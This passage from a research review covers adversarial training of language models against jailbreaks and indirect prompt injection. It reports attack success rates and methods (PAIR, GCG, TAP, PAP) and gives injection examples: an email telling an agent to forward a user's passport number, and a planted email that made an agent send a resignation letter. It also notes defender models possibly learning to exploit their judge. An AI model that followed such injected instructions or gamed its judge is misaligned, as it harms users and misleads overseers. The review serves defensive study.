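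AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam also held when PAIR attacked the finished Qwen models directly. PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of requests to the AdvGame model and 37.2% of requests to the Self-RedTeam model. GCG did about equally well against both, at 25.3% and 23.4%. But AdvGame also had much more computing power for training, with up to 48 hours on 16 processors per run, while Self-RedTeam typically used four processors for two to four hours. AdvGame training also made Llama-3.1-8B answer far fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts, 69.9% instead of 98.8%.

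### Exploiting the judge

In these games, the attacker gains when the judge labels a safe response harmful, and the defender gains when the judge misses a harmful one. Because both players keep training, they can find these mistakes and learn to cause them.

AdvGame's results suggest that this happens. With a judge that scored each response alone, both models earned higher rewards on validation prompts, yet the final defender gave more than three times as many harmful responses on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues see this as a sign of exploitation, but note that the rewards are hard to compare because they came from different judges. The defender could also have learned less well because the judge was less accurate, even if neither model exploited it.

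Liu and colleagues offer evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains are real. They trained a second model with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard, then graded it with WildGuard. It beat the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 measures, which would be surprising if that model had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard's errors. PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming also became less successful according to other judges.

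Their third reason is that several test collections come with their own labels. This is weaker evidence because the labels describe the prompts, and a classifier still has to determine whether each response is harmful or a refusal.

### Cycling and forgetting

Two models that keep adapting to each other may also repeat the same attacks and defenses. Suppose the defender learns to resist role-play, so the attacker switches to requests hidden in code. Role-play then disappears from the training prompts, the defender gradually loses its resistance to it, and the attacker can switch back.

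Even a very simple game can behave this way. Let the attacker choose a number x to make xy small, while the defender chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take steps of size η along their gradients at the same time,

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx, so x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

They circle the equilibrium, moving further from it with every step. With η = 0.1, their distance nearly triples over 200 steps. The average of their positions over time is much closer to the equilibrium, which may be partly why averaging helped AdvGame, although Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging stops the models from overfitting to recent changes. Language models are far more complicated, and penalties for moving away from the original model can dampen the circling.

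A developer can check for forgetting by testing each new target against all the old attackers, as Diao and colleagues did. Every old attacker became less successful with each update to the target, so it showed no sign of forgetting. But they ran only three rounds, which may be too few for the problem to appear.

One remedy is to keep training on old attacks. *DACE* (2026) stores successful attacks in an archive and mixes some of them with new ones in the defender's training. It updates its estimate of how threatening each stored attack is and discards attacks that have stopped working. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes training populations of attackers and defenders and scoring each against all of its opponents, so that neither side adapts to a single rival. It introduces no new algorithm, and scoring 20 attackers against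 20 defenders would take 400 pairings per round.

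## How well does the method hold up in large and deployed models?

Adversarial training still helps in large models, but it hasn't stopped attackers who can adapt to the trained model. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, and in one scenario an automated attacker still got it to leak private data in 94.6% of test conversations. OpenAI had better results with a small version of GPT-5, where training cut the success rate of paid human attackers by about two-thirds. The training's contribution is often hard to isolate because developers tend to change the filters or the whole model at the same time.

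### Does size help?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Nearly all of the tests used classifiers, for tasks such as recognising spam. An attack succeeded if a few added tokens made the model misclassify an input that it had previously got right.

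Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model to get 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they needed more computing power overall because each round required more of it.

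Larger models also coped better when the attack changed, up to a point. The training attack always put its tokens at the end of the input. When the researchers inserted them 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds its tokens at the end. As with held-out generators, robustness depended heavily on how closely the test attack resembled the training attack.

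### Does defence gain on attack?

Both sides can spend more. Let D be the computing power that the defender spends on adversarial training, and A the amount that an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. For each model size, Howe and colleagues found roughly a straight line when they plotted the logarithm of A against the logarithm of D, which means that

A ≈ c · Dˢ,

where s is the slope of the line and c depends on the model. The slope was below 1 for every size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the training would multiply the attacker's cost by only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4, and the defender would have to quadruple the training to double the attacker's cost. So if both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

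The lines for larger models were more favourable to the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing power than defending it. This is an extrapolation from a graph that covers one family of models on the spam task. They point out that they trained with GCG, which uses far more computing power than perturbing a model's internal numbers, so a more efficient kind of training might change the slopes.

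The comparison also leaves out that a defender trains a model once, whereas the attacker in these experiments ran a separate search for every input. Those searches would add up to a lot of compute for anyone who wants to break a model thousands of times, but not for someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

Later evidence from chat models doesn't suggest that robustness automatically improves with capability. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on successive versions of Google's Gemini, beginning in early 2024. The models became much more capable over that period, but their robustness didn't improve as much. Some versions that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

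### Gemini 2.5

The attacks on Gemini were *indirect prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in outside material the model reads, not in the user's prompt. For example, a user might ask the model to summarize their latest email, and the email might contain an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger.

The attacker doesn't know the passport number or the rest of the conversation in advance, so the same hidden text has to work in many conversations. If x is the hidden text, u the user's side of the conversation and d the private data, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

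E_(u,d) [ S(x, u, d) ],

where S is 1 if the model sends d to the attacker and 0 otherwise. Software can check this exactly, because the model either calls the right function with the right data or it doesn't. The results therefore don't depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as harmful. Attacks were also cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on finding a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

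To train Gemini 2.5, Google used several automated attackers to generate thousands of successful attacks. To get good responses to them, it added a warning to the prompt, which made the model ignore many of the attacks, and kept the responses that did only what the user had asked. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on these responses with the warning removed, and also used reinforcement learning against attacks.

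The researchers then ran new searches directly against Gemini 2.5. TAP and actor-critic write their attacks in ordinary language, while beam search builds strings of odd tokens. The table shows the percentage of test conversations in which each attacker stole a passport number using its best text. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attacker | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
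|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, but it is a reduction of 47 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms. Results varied widely by attack. Gemini 2.5 almost completely resisted odd strings but hardly resisted TAP's calendar attack. TAP also needed half as many queries to find its best calendar text against Gemini 2.5 as against Gemini 2.0.

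The calendar tool's unfamiliarity can't fully explain TAP's success, because the other two attackers' success rates fell more on the calendar than on email. Models may be harder to train against attacks written in ordinary language, which would fit the pattern in R2D2 and other models trained mainly against suffixes.

The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a new generation of the model. A fair control would be a copy of Gemini 2.5 trained without the attacks. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater capability made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language, in which case the table understates the benefit of the training. They also trained and tested with the same kinds of attackers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model resists other kinds.

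Another of their experiments shows why filters and other safeguards need separate tests. The warning that helped to produce the training data can also protect a finished model. It comes after the outside material and tells the model not to reveal private information. Against TAP's calendar attack, the results were:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 with the warning | 10.8% |
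| Gemini 2.5 without the warning | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 with the warning | 6.2% |

The warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement, while adversarial training and the change of model generation together account for at most 4.6 points. If Google had published only the last figure, readers would have overestimated the effect of adversarial training. The warning could also stop the model from sharing private data when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues think it may fail against more complicated attacks.

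### Why attackers must be able to adapt

An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against the defended model itself. Before running their new searches, Shi and colleagues tried a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

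Testing on a fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can also look for better ones. Adversarial training makes this bound less informative by removing the weaknesses that known attacks exploit, as Diao and colleagues found when they reused their original attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

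Adaptive attacks can also understate how vulnerable a defended model is. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attackers each. In 16 of the 24 cases, attacks optimised against the defended model did at least as well as attacks optimised against the undefended one. In the other eight they did worse, and the researchers suspect an effect like the gradient masking seen in image classifiers. Developers therefore need to test defended models with both kinds of attack.

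### ChatGPT Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI gave all users of its Atlas browser the adversarially trained version of its agent, which can click, type and send emails for them.

The attacker in that training was a language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. It could test an injection on a simulated agent, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the injection several times before finalizing it. Outside attackers can't read the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do. In one example, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead.

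Some of the attacks led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, making them more realistic than a test with a single function call. But OpenAI's account doesn't include success rates from before or after the update. The update also strengthened the safeguards around the model, so even a large drop in successful attacks wouldn't have shown that the training worked. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

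### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

OpenAI's best-documented test measures the effect of the training separately from that of the filters. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by their source. The company's system message has the highest priority, followed by instructions from the application's developer, then the user, then tool outputs such as web pages.

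Formally, let B be the set of responses that the higher-ranked instructions allow, and C the set that the next instruction allows. The model should pick a response from B ∩ C if there is one. Otherwise, it should ignore the lower-ranked instruction and pick from B. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a poem, the model can write a poem without the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no response satisfies both instructions, so the model should follow the system message.

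During training, an attacker model tried to get GPT-5-Mini to break the higher-ranked instruction. The attacker's weights never changed, but it could test each attempt on the current version of the target and then revise the attempt. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that a short computer program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word, so the two models couldn't learn to exploit a judge, as they may have done in self-play. But a program can't grade whether a response helps someone build a weapon, so the training had to generalise from much simpler rules.

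They then paid 127 people to attack the results. The attackers could revise their prompts as often as they liked, and those who succeeded at a given task shared a bounty, usually $510.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

The attackers tried harder against the trained model, but their success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. This is good evidence that the training worked because, unlike the Gemini comparison, this one started from the same model and added no filter. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each response, lowered the rate further to 7.1%. That is a drop from about 31 successes to 19, so some of it could be chance.

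The researchers didn't train another copy of the model on a fixed list of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching for difficult ones. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* also describes reinforcement learning on an instruction hierarchy, but with attack prompts that Guo and colleagues call fixed and less adversarial. It reports improvements across several model families and sizes, and attack success rates up to 20 percentage points lower. The two studies use models and tests that differ too much to say which approach works better.

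The human attackers also worked on the same types of task as in training. There is some evidence that the effect extends beyond those tasks. When the system message contained safety rules, the rate of unsafe responses on a separate collection of difficult conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The share of prompt injections the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on one internal test, though that test used a fixed set of attacks. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

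Guo and colleagues then trained an attacker against the finished model. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate kept climbing. Adding the output monitor slowed this increase considerably. In tests with fixed attacks, the monitor had seemed to add little to the trained model, so a developer who relied on those tests might have left out a useful safeguard.

After the training, graders preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over an older OpenAI model's 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions". Scores in science and mathematics held steady.

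Training on harmless prompts that looked like attacks greatly reduced over-refusal. In one such task, the system message gives the model a password and explains that it isn't secret, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. This remedy had partly worked on small open models, and it also seems to work on a much more capable one. However, OpenAI describes the trained version as an internal model, so these aren't results for a product in public use.

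### Tests of Anthropic's recent models

Outside researchers can attack a finished model without knowing how its developer trained it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1) using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the response as harmful.

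| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and stock role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewrites in a tree (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP and TAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The rows count attempts differently. Franco tried six fixed disguises on each request and counted every try separately, while in the TAP row, a whole search counts as one attempt. This doesn't explain the difference in results, because even if every successful disguise had broken a different request, the disguises would have broken only about 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% to Fable 5. These models evidently resist well-known tricks but remain vulnerable to attackers who revise their prompts.

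Newer models weren't always more robust. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 did worse than both on the combined measure. If only one or two of the judges' five votes are required, Opus 4.8 comes last instead, while Fable 5 comes first under every voting rule. Franco checked only small samples of the responses by hand.

The comparison between the two Fable models has a more serious weakness, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised the success rates of PAP and TAP by similar amounts, and writes that the TAP gap disappears among prompts that got a reply. But the paper's table still shows a gap on those prompts, 12.1% for Fable 5.1 against 9.7% for Fable 5. A stronger attacker also might not help both methods equally, since PAP gets only one try and may depend more on how well the attacker writes. Running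 the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much the change of attacker affected the comparison.

Safeguards outside the model may also partly explain Fable 5's good result. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the PAP and TAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Franco treats these as cases where the model declined to engage, but refusals usually include text, and a filter could also produce an empty reply. Among prompts that got a non-empty reply, TAP succeeded about equally often against the two models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The study doesn't compare versions of the same model with and without adversarial training, so it can't show whether that training made any of the models more robust.
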